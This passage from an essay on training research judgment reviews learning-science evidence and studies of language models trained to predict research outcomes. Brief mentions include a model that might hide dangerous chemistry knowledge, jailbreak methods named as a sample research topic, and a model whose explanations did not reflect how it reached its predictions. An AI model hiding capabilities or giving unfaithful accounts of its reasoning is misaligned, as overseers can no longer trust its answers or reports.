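3. The two forces add up to 12 kN, so the left support provides 8 kN.
4. The load is nearer the left support, so it makes sense that this support carries more.

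A student who sees why the solution starts at a support can use the same trick when the load moves or a second load appears.

In 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper compared these two ways of teaching algebra. Some students solved a series of equations, while others alternated between studying a solved equation and solving a similar one. Those who had studied examples then solved similar equations faster and with fewer mistakes, but had no such advantage on equations with a different structure. *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006) lists many later experiments that found this worked-example effect with other learners and materials.

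Kirschner and colleagues explain the effect by the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is consciously thinking about. Estimates of its capacity for new information range from about four to seven items, and people may be able to work with only two or three of them at once. This limit largely doesn't apply to knowledge already in long-term memory. Strong chess players can reproduce a position from a real game after a brief look because they recognize familiar patterns, but they do no better than beginners when the pieces are placed at random. Matuschak, in notes on Sweller and Cooper's *The Use of Worked Examples*, names this chess research as one of the paper's inspirations.

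A beginner who has no stored pattern for the beam has to search for a solution, usually by comparing the current state with the goal and looking for a step that narrows the gap. Likourezos and Kalyuga describe this search as a heavy load on a beginner's working memory. The beginner can find the answer without learning much, because the search leaves little capacity for noticing why the successful step worked.

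### When solved examples get in the way

An engineering student who already calculates turning effects about a support without thinking gains nothing from an explanation of why to do it. They still have to read the explanation and match it to what they know, which takes effort they could have spent on a new problem. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* uses "expertise" to mean knowledge of a particular kind of task, so a second-year student can be an expert on simple beams.

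The reversal appears to be about as large as the original effect. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, which pooled 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support (effect size 0.51), while those with a lot did better with less (0.43). The pattern was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. The studies varied support in many ways, so these figures cover more than worked examples.

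This makes it risky to sort alignment researchers into beginners and experts only once, at the start of a course. Someone who has debugged training runs for three years may recognize a failing run at a glance but have chosen only one research problem. They would probably waste time on solved cases about debugging but benefit from solved cases about choosing problems.

### The dispute over guidance

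Kirschner and colleagues drew a much broader conclusion from the worked-example research. They classed discovery learning, inquiry learning and problem-based learning as "minimally guided" teaching, and wrote that half a century of research had provided "overwhelming and unambiguous evidence" against it. In an experiment they considered very important, David Klahr and Milena Nigam found that far more children learned a scientific skill from direct instruction than from discovery, and that the few who discovered it understood it no better than those who were taught it.

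They also objected to a common argument for teaching through research-like projects, that students should learn science the way scientists do it. Scientists investigate with years of knowledge in long-term memory that students don't have. This objection applies to alignment fellowships too. Although researchers run projects, running one may not be the best way to learn how to choose one.

Cindy Hmelo-Silver and colleagues replied in 2007 that problem-based and inquiry learning give students more than minimal guidance. In the courses they had in mind, tutors ask questions that direct attention to what matters, worksheets and software break the task into stages, and students may get a short explanation when they need it. Hmelo-Silver had written in 2004, in a passage that Kirschner and colleagues quote, that there might be a place for direct instruction on a "just-in-time basis".

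Both sides could be right about different courses. The early McMaster programme, where tutors gave little direction, is fairly close to what Kirschner and colleagues were attacking, but a course with trained tutors and carefully staged problems is not. In *Putting Students on the Path to Learning*, Clark, Kirschner and Sweller (2012) later described their opponents as favouring "unguided or partly guided" instruction. That wording covers many more courses, including some that Hmelo-Silver and colleagues would defend, but experiments in which students got no help provide little evidence about those courses.

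The debate resumed in the 2020s. Ton de Jong and colleagues argued in 2023 that guided inquiry teaches concepts better overall than direct instruction, and that combining the two is often best. Sweller and colleagues maintained in a 2024 response that beginners need explicit instruction first. By then, hardly anyone was defending unguided discovery, and much of the remaining disagreement was about how soon students should get the explanation.

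The debate was also about which experiments count. A researcher who changes only one thing, such as whether students see a solution, can be fairly sure what caused any difference. But the comparison group in such experiments often solves problems with no feedback and no lesson afterwards, which few teachers would recommend. Studies of whole inquiry courses compare teaching that schools actually use, but, like comparisons of medical curricula, they change too much at once to isolate the cause of any difference.

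### Struggling first and learning afterwards

In Manu Kapur's method, called productive failure, students attempt a problem they have not learned how to solve, usually fail, and then get a lesson that builds on their attempts. The comparison group gets the lesson first and then solves problems, so both groups receive an explanation.

For the beam, students might spend twenty minutes inventing rules for how the supports share the load. One group proposes that each support always carries half. Another sketches the load at the far left, sees that the left support would have to carry all of it, and concludes that the rule must depend on distance. Neither group has found the method, but when the teacher introduces turning effects, the students already know what the method has to explain.

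*Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021) reports on a course at ETH Zurich that used the method and on a meta-analysis of this research, in which Tanmay Sinha and Kapur pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Students who struggled first did better on tests of conceptual understanding and transfer by 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), which puts the average student in that group ahead of about 64% of those who were taught first. The order made almost no difference on tests of carrying out a procedure.

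Attempting problems before instruction had a larger advantage when students produced several solutions, worked in groups, and then had a lesson that discussed those solutions. The advantage tended to grow with age. Instruction first worked slightly better for children in roughly the second to fifth grades and for general skills such as designing an experiment that isolates one variable.

That exception is important for alignment, because choosing a control is this kind of skill. *Does Instruction-First or Problem-Solving-First Depend on Learners' Prior Knowledge?* (He, Fiorella and Lemons, 2025) mentions one example, where third graders learned more about experimentation when they saw a demonstration first. Sinha and Kapur discuss a possible explanation from Catherine Chase and David Klahr, that a student exploring alone gets little feedback about which goal to pursue. The student may try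 to produce a good result instead of finding out what causes it. A newcomer to alignment could make the same mistake by trying out ways to stop a model deferring to users before checking whether it defers at all.

Faithful versions of productive failure worked better, but their larger effects could come partly from the design features and partly from looser controls. In about half the comparisons, the groups differed only in the order of the lesson and the problem, and those studies met about 32% of Sinha and Kapur's design criteria on average. The other studies met about 77%, but they often involved whole classes, which might have had different teachers or materials. However, Sinha and Kapur did not find a significant interaction between the design features and how tightly the studies were controlled.

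The evidence from the ETH course is even weaker. Students could attempt extra exercises before five key lectures each semester, and about 60% did. Their success rate was 20% higher than the historical average of 55%, but students who volunteer for difficult extra work would probably have passed more often anyway.

He and colleagues ran a stronger test with the same biochemistry lesson in two university classes, and got opposite results. They randomly assigned students to watch a video about how molecules attract each other either before or after attempting problems. In an introductory class of 367, students who tried the problems first scored higher on similar problems (6.3 points out of 24 against 5.1, an effect size of roughly 0.3). In a more advanced class of 138, students who watched the video first did better (10.7 against 9.5, roughly 0.25). Neither class showed a significant difference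 on problems that looked less similar.

Neither theory predicted this. Worked-example researchers would expect the less prepared students to need the lesson first, and Kapur would expect struggling first to help both classes. Kapur and colleagues point out that even the advanced students were novices at these particular problems, so the working-memory account could explain their result, but it can't easily explain the introductory class's. Differences in prior knowledge within each class did not significantly change which order worked better. Students who struggled first also watched the video closer to the final test, which could have helped them remember it. That would weaken the introductory result and strengthen the advanced one.

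It also isn't clear that failing is the useful part. *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction*, by Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel, found no conclusive evidence in earlier work that students benefit from generating their own solutions. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), a meta-analysis of 118 comparisons, found no significant advantage for problem-solving over other activities that help students make sense of a topic before a lesson. Giving students more help while they struggled made no significant difference. In *The effect of contrasting cases during problem solving* (2020), an experiment by Loibl, Tillema and colleagues, delaying the lesson did not by itself improve understanding, and students who had the lesson first were more fluent at the procedure.

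Chen and Kalyuga (2019), in *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction*, suggest that some of these conflicts may be explained by the complexity of the material, meaning how many elements a learner has to consider together. In experiments by Greg Ashman and colleagues, which He and colleagues describe, fifth graders learned about energy-efficient lighting. When the material was simpler, students who had the lesson first did better only on problems like the ones they had practised. When it was more complex, they also did better on unfamiliar problems. Most research decisions have many interacting parts, which is a reason to be careful about having beginners try problems before they have had a lesson.

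### Engineering courses and engineering failures

Problem-based learning spread from medicine to engineering. *Problem-Based Learning in an Undergraduate Electrical Engineering Course* (2010) describes an early study of it there, and Aman Yadav and colleagues published the full results in 2011. They taught 55 students four topics, alternating between lectures and problem-based learning, and tested them before and after each topic. The students gained about twice as much from the problem-based topics but said they had learned more from the lectures.

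Each student experienced both methods, so differences between students cannot explain the result. The choice of topics still could, since each method covered only two and some may have left more room for improvement. The study compared problems with lectures, and a lecture can explain a principle without showing how anyone uses it, so Yadav and colleagues' results do not conflict with the evidence for worked examples.

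The students' mistaken impression fits other research. According to Kirschner and colleagues, Richard Clark found that less able students who chose a less guided version of a course tended to like it even though they learned less from it. He also found that more able students enjoyed highly structured courses but achieved less in them.

Engineers also learn from case histories of structures that failed. In 1981, two suspended walkways collapsed in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. In the original design, both walkways hung from the same long rods, so the nuts under the upper walkway held up only that walkway. The builders replaced each long rod with two shorter ones and hung the lower walkway from the beams of the upper one. The nuts under the upper walkway then had to hold up both, which doubled the force on them. A teacher can show students drawings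 of both designs and ask what each nut supports before revealing what happened.

The case involves more than the one obvious mistake, because investigators found that even the original design fell well short of the building code. A class that discusses only the doubled force would miss this. Students also know that a case about a collapse must contain a serious error, whereas a practising engineer looking at a drawing doesn't know whether it contains one. Mixing in designs that look odd but are safe would give students practice at telling safe designs from unsafe ones.

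Controlled evidence about learning from other people's mistakes comes mostly from smaller tasks, such as a page of mathematics with an error in it. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025) pooled 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared flawed examples with correct ones or with problem-solving. It found that students learned more from the flawed examples when someone explained the error or prompted them to explain it. Anyone who shows alignment researchers a badly controlled experiment should therefore at least ask them what is wrong with it. It is uncertain whether the result would hold for a long case history, because an error in an equation is much easier to identify than the causes of a collapse.

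### Problems without a single method

Most research on worked examples used highly structured tasks like the beam problem, which has one correct pair of forces. The findings may not apply to hard cases, which have no single correct answer. In *The worked example and expertise reversal effect in less structured tasks*, Nievelstein, van Gog and colleagues (2013) tested whether they apply to less structured tasks by teaching law students to reason about legal cases. This is the most relevant experiment of its kind for research judgment because the students have to decide which facts matter, find the rules that apply and build an argument.

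In her doctoral thesis, *Learning law*, Nievelstein attributes students' serious difficulties with such cases to the complexity of the subject, how people acquire knowledge in it, and law schools' habit of teaching through "learning by doing". A student new to the law who is given a case to solve must look for relevant rules without knowing the concepts that organize them. The student is in a similar position to the beginner with the beam, but has far more to search through.

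Nievelstein and colleagues found that both novice and advanced law students learned more from studying solved cases than from solving them, even though the advanced students knew significantly more at the start. A plausible explanation is that legal reasoning takes so long to learn that even the advanced students had not yet mastered the method.

The result is encouraging for alignment, but a legal case is less open-ended than a choice between research projects. Lawyers largely agree on what a good argument must contain, even when they disagree about the conclusion, so a teacher can write a solved case that most of them would accept. As the TASTE experiment showed, experienced alignment researchers often disagree about which of two proposals is better, so a solved case about choosing projects would contain more of its writer's opinion. Learners could still pick up which questions to ask,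 but they would have less reason to trust the final choice.

Guidance also doesn't have to include a solution. Kirschner and colleagues describe an experiment by Rob Nadolski and colleagues in which law students prepared a legal case with or without a worksheet describing the phases of the work and giving rules of thumb. Those with the worksheet wrote more coherent and accurate cases. On a similar worksheet for a research decision, learners might list the rival explanations of a result, what each predicts, and the easiest experiment that could distinguish them. The worksheet's writer and colleagues would have to agree on which questions to include, but not on the answer.

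Law students may still need to solve cases themselves. Glöckner, Towfigh and Traxler (2013), in *Development of legal expertise*, analysed 71,405 observations from a year in which advanced students practised on complex cases. Students' performance rose steadily with the number of practice exams they took, though the gains shrank slightly as they took more. Some of the improvement may have come from other study during the year, and the study had no comparison group that read solved cases. Still, the results don't suggest that practice on difficult cases stops being useful after the first few.

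### An order for beginners and for experienced researchers

The evidence supports starting beginners with solved cases when a decision has a teachable method. For example, a solved case about testing whether a model defers to users would explain why the researcher asks each question with and without the user's opinion, and why a simpler design fails. Learners would then have to explain one of the steps themselves, because they can easily read a solution and think they understand it when they don't.

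The next case could give the rival explanations but leave out the experiment, and the one after that could give only the puzzling result. Teachers often call this gradual removal of steps "fading". *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?* describes a related approach in which students both study solved examples and work with computer tutors that choose problems and give hints. The tutors help students acquire a skill but seem less effective at drawing their attention to the underlying principles. Learners should probably move on when they can justify the missing step in a new case, since a fixed number of examples would be too few for some and too many for others.

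It is worth letting learners struggle briefly with a problem before a lesson about concepts, at least if they are adults who know enough to produce several plausible answers. A teacher could present the pattern that reversed in one of twelve subject areas and ask small groups whether to investigate it. Some will call it a discovery and others will dismiss it as chance, perhaps without being able to say how likely a chance reversal is. The teacher can then use their arguments to explain how repeated testing produces false alarms. The lesson has to follow soon, because studies of productive failure tested struggle followed by teaching and don't support leaving learners without an explanation.

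Experienced researchers should usually get the unsolved case first, commit to a choice at the decision point, and then read the commentary. For familiar decisions, such as what to change after a failed training run, they already know the patterns that a solved case would teach. But few people have often had to choose a research problem, and Nievelstein and colleagues found that advanced students still benefited from solved examples of a complex task. Even senior researchers might therefore alternate between reading how someone else chose a problem and choosing one themselves, as Sweller and Cooper's students alternated between solved and unsolved equations.

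A course can open each group of cases with a short unsolved one to decide where each learner should start. A learner who immediately asks whether the model knew the right answers can skip the solved case about that control. If the same learner cannot give a reason for preferring one project to another, they should start with a solved case in the group on choosing problems, even if they have run many experiments.

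## Does judgment practised on cases carry over to new situations?

A learner can get steadily better at a course's cases and still choose badly in their own research. Transfer, which means applying what one learned from one problem to another that looks different, is hard to achieve even within a single profession. In 1978, Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka reported that a doctor's success on one diagnostic case poorly predicted the same doctor's success on another. Later studies found correlations between cases of about 0.1 to 0.2, which means that doctors' results on one case explain at most about 4% of the variation in their results on another.

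Medical educators call this case specificity. The usual explanation is that diagnosis depends heavily on knowledge of the illness in question, and a doctor who knows a lot about hearts may know little about kidneys. *LCS*, a study of diagnostic expertise based on Feltovich's thesis, reports that Elstein's team and another group found no difference in how experts and novices reasoned through a case. In *Research in clinical reasoning*, Norman reviewed over thirty years of such work and found little evidence for a general reasoning skill.

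Kreiter, in *Case Specificity*, raises the possibility that some of this is measurement error. Suppose each case measures skill so roughly that two equivalent versions of it would correlate at only 0.3. A measured correlation of 0.15 between different cases would then imply a true correlation of 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5, and doctors would be much more consistent than they look. Even so, one or two cases would be too few to judge a learner. If cases correlate at 0.1 to 0.2, a test needs 12 to 27 of them to reach a reliability of 0.75, by the same formula that gave the number of grant reviewers a funder needs.

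People may also fail to notice that something they know applies to a new problem. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to kill it would also damage the healthy tissue in the ray's path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some people had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down several roads at once. In a typical experiment of this kind, about 75% of those who have read the story find the solution once the experimenter suggests that the story might help.

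Without that hint, people use the story much less. In one of Gick and Holyoak's 1983 experiments, 40% of those who had read it found the solution unprompted. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found that people who read the story but got no hint did no better than people who had never read it. When Gick and Holyoak showed people only a diagram of the principle, 7% solved the problem unprompted and 60% did after a hint, so many of them had learned something useful but hadn't thought to use it.

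Researchers rarely get such hints. Someone who has studied the case about a model that agrees with mistaken users may not think of it a year later, when a different model fails a chemistry test. A course that puts all its cases about controls under the heading "Controls" gives learners the hint every time, so it never tests whether they could do without it.

### Comparing two cases

Gick and Holyoak found that people were more likely to solve the tumour problem unprompted if they had read two stories with the same underlying solution. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) studied the limits of this effect and suggest that people who see several examples may form a general rule, which helps them more with a new problem than the examples do.

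The benefit can disappear when the setting changes. Spencer and Weisberg (1986) varied the delay before people met the tumour problem and the setting in which they met it. After a six-minute delay, they found weak transfer when the setting stayed the same and none when it changed. A researcher may need a lesson months after a course, in a setting unlike a classroom.

Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner tested comparison by teaching management students about contingent contracts, in which the terms depend on what happens later. For example, a landlord who expects a café to thrive and a tenant who fears it will fail could agree on a rent that rises with sales. The students read two negotiation cases that used such a contract. Some compared the cases and wrote down their similarities, while others considered each case separately. In a later practice negotiation about something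 else, those who had compared the cases were more likely to propose a contingent contract. Since both groups had read the same cases, the comparison probably made the difference. The final negotiation was closer to real work than a puzzle, but it was still a classroom exercise.

In 2013, Louis Alfieri and colleagues pooled many experiments on comparing cases and found a moderate average benefit. The benefit was larger when learners looked for similarities, when the teacher explained the principle after the comparison, and when the test came immediately. The last result suggests that some of the benefit fades.

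An alignment teacher could pair the model that agrees with mistaken users with one that does badly on questions about dangerous chemistry. The second model might lack the knowledge, or it might be hiding it. In both cases a wrong answer has two possible causes, and the researcher needs to find out how the model answers when it has no reason to get the question wrong. A learner who studies only the first case may remember just a way to test for flattery, while one who studies both and writes down what they share has a rule that might also help with a model that produces faulty code.

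### Mixing and contrasting cases

Rose Hatala, Lee Brooks and Geoffrey Norman (2003) taught students to read electrocardiograms, which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. Students who practised on a mixture of diagnoses read new traces more accurately than students who practised one diagnosis at a time. A student who has just seen five traces of heart attacks can guess what the sixth will show, and so gets little practice at deciding which diagnosis fits. The new traces showed the same conditions the students had practised, so the study shows that mixing helps people tell familiar diagnoses apart, but not that it helps with unfamiliar ones.

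In an alignment course, mixing would mean presenting unlabelled cases in an order such as a missing control, a chance result, and then a sound experiment. Learners would probably make more mistakes during the course. A teacher who judged the course by how smoothly practice went might therefore prefer not to mix the cases, even though that is the worse arrangement.

Daniel Schwartz and John Bransford (1998) used contrasts to prepare psychology students for a lecture. Some students looked for patterns in simplified results from memory experiments, while others summarized a text on the subject. Both groups then heard the same lecture about the theory. The students who had analysed the data were better at predicting the results of a new experiment. Students who analysed the data twice and heard no lecture did poorly, so they seem to have needed the explanation as well. This fits the research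 on productive failure. The study is especially relevant here because predicting the result of an experiment is part of research judgment.

### Ranking options and then reading the experts' reasons

Neil Hintze, a New York fire chief, developed a training method in 2008 that is similar to a course of hard cases. He and the psychologist Gary Klein later turned it into ShadowBox, which Klein and Borders describe and test in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (2016).

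The trainee reads a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one, the trainee ranks three to six options, which may be actions, goals, warning signs to watch or information to look for, and writes down the reasons for the ranking. The trainee then sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options and reads a summary of their reasons. If the experts could not settle a disagreement, the summary includes the minority view. Finally, the trainee writes down what the experts noticed that he or she had missed. The experts do their part once, in advance, so the method can train any number of people without them.

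Klein and Borders think people learn mainly by comparing reasons, and that seeing how well their rankings match keeps them interested. They cite a 1950 experiment in which Benjamin Bloom and Lois Broder gave struggling students records of successful students thinking aloud. The struggling students worked out the differences for themselves, and their scores rose.

Hintze tried the method on 29 recently promoted fire officers, who each completed four scenarios in a day. On the last scenario, the 14 who had received the experts' feedback scored 86.9 for agreement with the experts, compared with 73.6 for the 15 who had not. Hintze did not adjust for the officers' starting level. He also led the discussions himself, and the officers may have learned as much from him as from the experts' written reasons.

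Klein and Borders tested the training without an instructor. About 60 Marines worked through four scenarios about dealing with civilians, such as calming a crowd after Marines had accidentally shot and injured three children. Among Marines who got feedback, the share of decisions on which their first choice matched the panel's rose from 46% in the first scenario to 59% in the last. Marines who got no feedback ended at 44%. The effect size was 0.63, but each scenario had only three or four decisions, so the final gap was about half a decision. Klein and Borders say they randomly assigned Marines at each of two bases, but all the Marines who got feedback were at one base, and about half of those who got none were at the other. The two groups started with similar scores, though.

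In a second trial, 30 Army officers worked through the same scenarios on tablets in an average of 47 minutes. Their agreement with the panel rose from 48% to 58%, although it fell for a third of them. This trial had no comparison group.

All these trials measured how closely trainees came to agree with the experts, so the choice of experts matters a lot. Klein and Borders started with eight experts and dropped five whose answers didn't fit the aim of gaining civilians' trust. They had a reason for this, since the five had seen a lot of combat but had rarely worked cooperatively with civilians. But it meant the researchers decided what good judgment was before they measured it. A Marine who worked out that the panel usually preferred the friendlier option could also have scored well without understanding the situation any better. Klein and Borders tried to limit this by asking Marines separately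 what they would do and what they thought the panel would do, and scoring only the first answer.

*How can we help novice child protection social workers*, a randomized trial with 83 trainee social workers, tested video feedback from experienced practitioners. Accuracy, which again meant agreement with the experts, rose from 31% to 75% with feedback and from 32% to 63% without it. Feedback therefore added about 13 percentage points, but most of the improvement occurred without it. Trainees who got no feedback may have learned from working through the scenarios and giving reasons, or the later scenarios may have been easier.

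None of these trials followed trainees into their jobs, and Klein and Borders acknowledge that they don't know whether agreeing with experts leads to better work. ShadowBox's *Case Studies*, published by the company that sells the training, reports an average improvement of 13% among child welfare workers over six months, but that figure also compares test scores from before and after training. In Scotland, doctors training in internal medicine now discuss videos of experienced colleagues at work. *Into the light* (Tallentire, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trainees found it easier to criticize an expert on video than a classmate, and that most liked the sessions. The evaluation asked learners and teachers what they thought of the sessions, but did not measure the doctors' decisions.

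When Klein and Borders asked social workers what they would do, their answers tended to follow the official guidelines. Highly skilled workers differed much more from ordinary ones when asked which signs to watch. An alignment case might therefore ask which result a learner would check first, as well as whether to continue the project.

### Why learners should commit first

Skipping the ranking and showing learners how experts decide would be quicker. The blog Nintil argues that a large library of examples of experts at work, with enough context, could help people learn skills faster when experts cannot fully explain them, but calls this a hypothesis that still needs testing. For instance, a cook may be unable to define when a steak is done, but someone who watches enough steaks being cooked may learn to tell.

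People can feel they are learning when they aren't. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) reports six experiments with 2,225 people. In three of them, people watched a short video of a skilled performance either once or twenty times. In the dart experiment, some people then predicted their score and others threw a dart. In the other two, everyone made a prediction and then tried the task. The table shows average scores.

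| Task | Predicted, after 1 viewing | Predicted, after 20 | Actual, after 1 viewing | Actual, after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing a dart (0–100 points) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalking (rated 1–10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze in reverse (0–100%) | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

Watching the video more often raised people's expectations every time but never significantly changed how well they did. In another experiment, people watched someone juggle bowling pins and then held the pins for a minute without juggling them. Their rating of how much they had learned fell from 3.1 to 2.2 out of 7. Ratings barely changed among people who instead wrote a step-by-step explanation of the juggling.

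These were all physical skills, and nobody had time to practise. Kardas and O'Brien also found that spending longer reading instructions for a trick did not make people significantly more confident. Written cases may therefore mislead learners less than videos do. But an expert's choice, like a mentor's answer, can easily seem obvious once the reader knows it.

Learners should therefore commit to an answer before they see anyone else's. Making the choice is the equivalent of picking up the bowling pins. Writing down a ranking also keeps learners from quietly revising it afterwards. Beginners often learn more from solved cases, so they can study one first and then commit to an answer on the next, which will show whether they learned anything from the first.

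### From a game to real patients

The trial that measured judgment furthest from its training setting studied emergency doctors at hospitals without a major trauma centre. These doctors often don't transfer severely injured patients to one, although guidelines recommend it. Joseph points out in *You can’t nudge your way out of a clinical judgment problem* that the typical doctor in the trial saw only two severely injured older patients a year. Like researchers choosing problems, these doctors get very little practice from experience alone.

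*Using a theory-based, customized video game as an educational tool* (Mohan, Angus and colleagues, 2024) describes the training, an adventure game called *Night Shift*. The player is a young doctor who searches for a missing grandfather while treating patients, and who sees what happens to the patients after each decision. In later sessions, the player sorts ten cases in 90 seconds, compares cases in a structured way, and gets feedback and a debriefing. Because the game combines several of the methods described above, the trial cannot show which of them worked.

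Mohan, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Serious Games to Increase the Implementation of Trauma Triage Guidelines*, randomly assigned 800 doctors to the game or to their usual education. They asked players to spend two hours on it initially and 20 minutes every three months after that, and followed both groups' older patients for a year through insurance claims. Doctors assigned the game failed to transfer 49% of severely injured patients, compared with 57% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 7 percentage points (confidence interval 0.8 to 13). Deaths and readmissions did not clearly differ. According to Joseph, the effect was strongest in the 30 days after doctors played and then faded, so the effect of a single course might not have lasted the year.

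Doctors can miss fewer severe injuries either by recognizing them better or by transferring more patients of every kind. *An Educational Video Game in Trauma Triage at Nontrauma Centers* (Mohan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2025) used simulated patients to measure these two changes separately. The game made doctors considerably more willing to transfer patients (effect size 0.6) but only slightly better at telling severe injuries from minor ones (0.2). Doctors who had played the game failed to transfer 22% of severely injured patients, compared with 38% for the others, but slightly more of the patients they transferred had only minor injuries. The comparison is imperfect because 87% of the game group used the simulation and only 58% of the other group did. With real patients, the share of unnecessary transfers did not rise.

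A course full of flawed experiments could similarly make alignment researchers more suspicious of every result without making them much better at telling sound results from unsound ones. They would catch more false findings but also spend more weeks rechecking true ones.

The doctors applied what they had learned from imaginary patients to real ones, and the effect was still measurable over a year. But they made the same decision in both settings, and a guideline defined the right answer. The tests in the other experiments also required the same principle, diagnosis or kind of choice as the training. So it is reasonable to hope that varied practice at choosing controls would help researchers choose controls in their own projects, particularly if they returned to the cases every few months. These experiments give no reason to expect that this practice would also help them choose what to work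 on.

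## What happens when language models are trained on past research results?

Cases can teach people to predict which research ideas will work only if past results contain patterns that help to predict new ones. Researchers can test for such patterns fairly directly by training a language model on thousands of past results and then asking it to predict newer ones. Several teams have done this, and their models predicted new results better than chance. In the few comparisons with experts, the models also did better than the experts.

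### Predicting which idea works better

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare two research ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards. The model reads a description of each idea, without its results, and predicts which will do better across a set of at least three benchmarks, or standard tests. The right answer is the idea that won on more of them.

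The team took ideas and results from conference papers. They paired only ideas compared in the same paper, because different papers may test ideas differently. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included an idea published after June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1. Students checked the test pairs against the original papers in four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

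Before training on the 6,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose correctly 51.9% of the time, even with a tool that found and summarized relevant earlier papers. After training, it reached 77%. The older GPT-3.5 improved only from 45% to 54% on the same pairs, perhaps because it reasoned less well and knew less about recent research. A learner with little background might also get little from cases that would help someone better prepared.

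GPT-4.1 may have had some ability to choose the right idea from a pair before training. The team asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%.

Authors usually publish a new method because it beats older ones, so a model might also learn to recognize the new method without learning anything about why methods work. But the trained system did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea didn't mislead it much either.

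Wen and colleagues then used a language model to suggest other shortcuts and tested 289 of them. The system averaged 81% on pairs where a shortcut pointed to the right answer and 69% where it pointed to the wrong one. It seems to have relied on some of these features, such as how complicated or specialized an idea was, but they don't explain most of its success.

The most realistic test used 33 unpublished comparisons between a new idea and a standard method. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system correctly predicted 21 of the 33 results, or 63.6%. Coin tosses would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence that the system can judge unpublished ideas.

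### How the experts did

For comparison, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 language processing researchers, five for each of five topics, including alignment. The experts judged 45 pairs and spent about nine minutes on each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). The system was less accurate on these pairs than on the full test, where it scored 77%, so the 77% should not be compared with the experts' 48.9%.

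A difference of seven pairs is only moderate evidence that the system was better, but there is little sign that the experts did more than guess. Each expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to agreement among conference reviewers. Even five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it.

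The best expert on each topic did somewhat better, with a combined accuracy of 60%. However, the team chose the best experts using the same pairs it scored them on. If five people guessed by tossing coins on each topic's roughly nine pairs, the best of them would average about 69%. The 60% is therefore not evidence that some experts had the skill and others lacked it.

The system's success suggests that the experts did poorly partly because they had not learned the available patterns, not only because the outcomes were unpredictable. Teaching people these patterns might therefore help, although a pattern that a model can learn from thousands of examples may be too faint for a person to notice.

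### Bare outcomes and explanations

Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on its own arguments. For each pair, the model wrote several arguments, and the team kept only those that reached the right answer. Accuracy after this training was 48%, compared with 77% after training on outcomes alone.

The experiment doesn't show that learners need only the outcomes, because the team probably trained GPT-4.1 on many bad arguments. The model was close to chance when it wrote them, and when there are two options, a bad argument will reach the right answer about half the time. Expert commentary of the kind that ShadowBox trainees read could be much more useful.

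People also can't practise on the same scale. At nine minutes each, 6,000 pairs would take 900 hours, or more than 22 working weeks. A learner who studies fifty cases needs to get more from each one, and a good explanation of which details mattered can help.

A later study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), had more success training a model to explain its predictions. It collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards and asked models which idea in each pair would score higher on a particular benchmark. Training on outcomes raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 20% to 77.1%. The much larger GPT-5 scored 61.1% without this training. When the team showed the small model examples of reasoning and then rewarded it for reasoning its way to the right answer, it reached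 71%.

The model's explanations did not always reflect how it made its predictions. One version's explanations increasingly shrank to superficial claims, such as that one idea was more recent, even when the descriptions contained no dates. Yet this version scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test pairs, the highest of the team's models. A model can therefore predict well while giving explanations that would teach a learner nothing.

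The small model's skill carried over only partly to other fields. On comparisons from areas such as speech synthesis and chemistry, the version trained on outcomes scored 46%. Mule and colleagues also required the right answer with the two options in both orders, so 46% is still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the drop was probably due to harder questions, because GPT-5 also fell to 46%. But the small model no longer beat GPT-5, which fits the evidence from medicine that skill depends heavily on the kind of case.

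### Different labels teach different judgments

A benchmark win shows that a method works on an agreed test, but not whether the test was worth improving on or how large the improvement was. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) addresses size by asking models to estimate the score itself.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to measure how good an idea was. They trained models to pick the more cited paper in about 720,000 pairs of titles and abstracts, matched by field and date. Their best model's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, close to the 81.6% that GPT-5.4 scored without the training. Versions of the same model trained only on computer science also improved by 3 to 7 points in other fields. The model trained on all fields became better at predicting which conference submissions reviewers would rate more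 highly, so it had learned something broader than citation counts.

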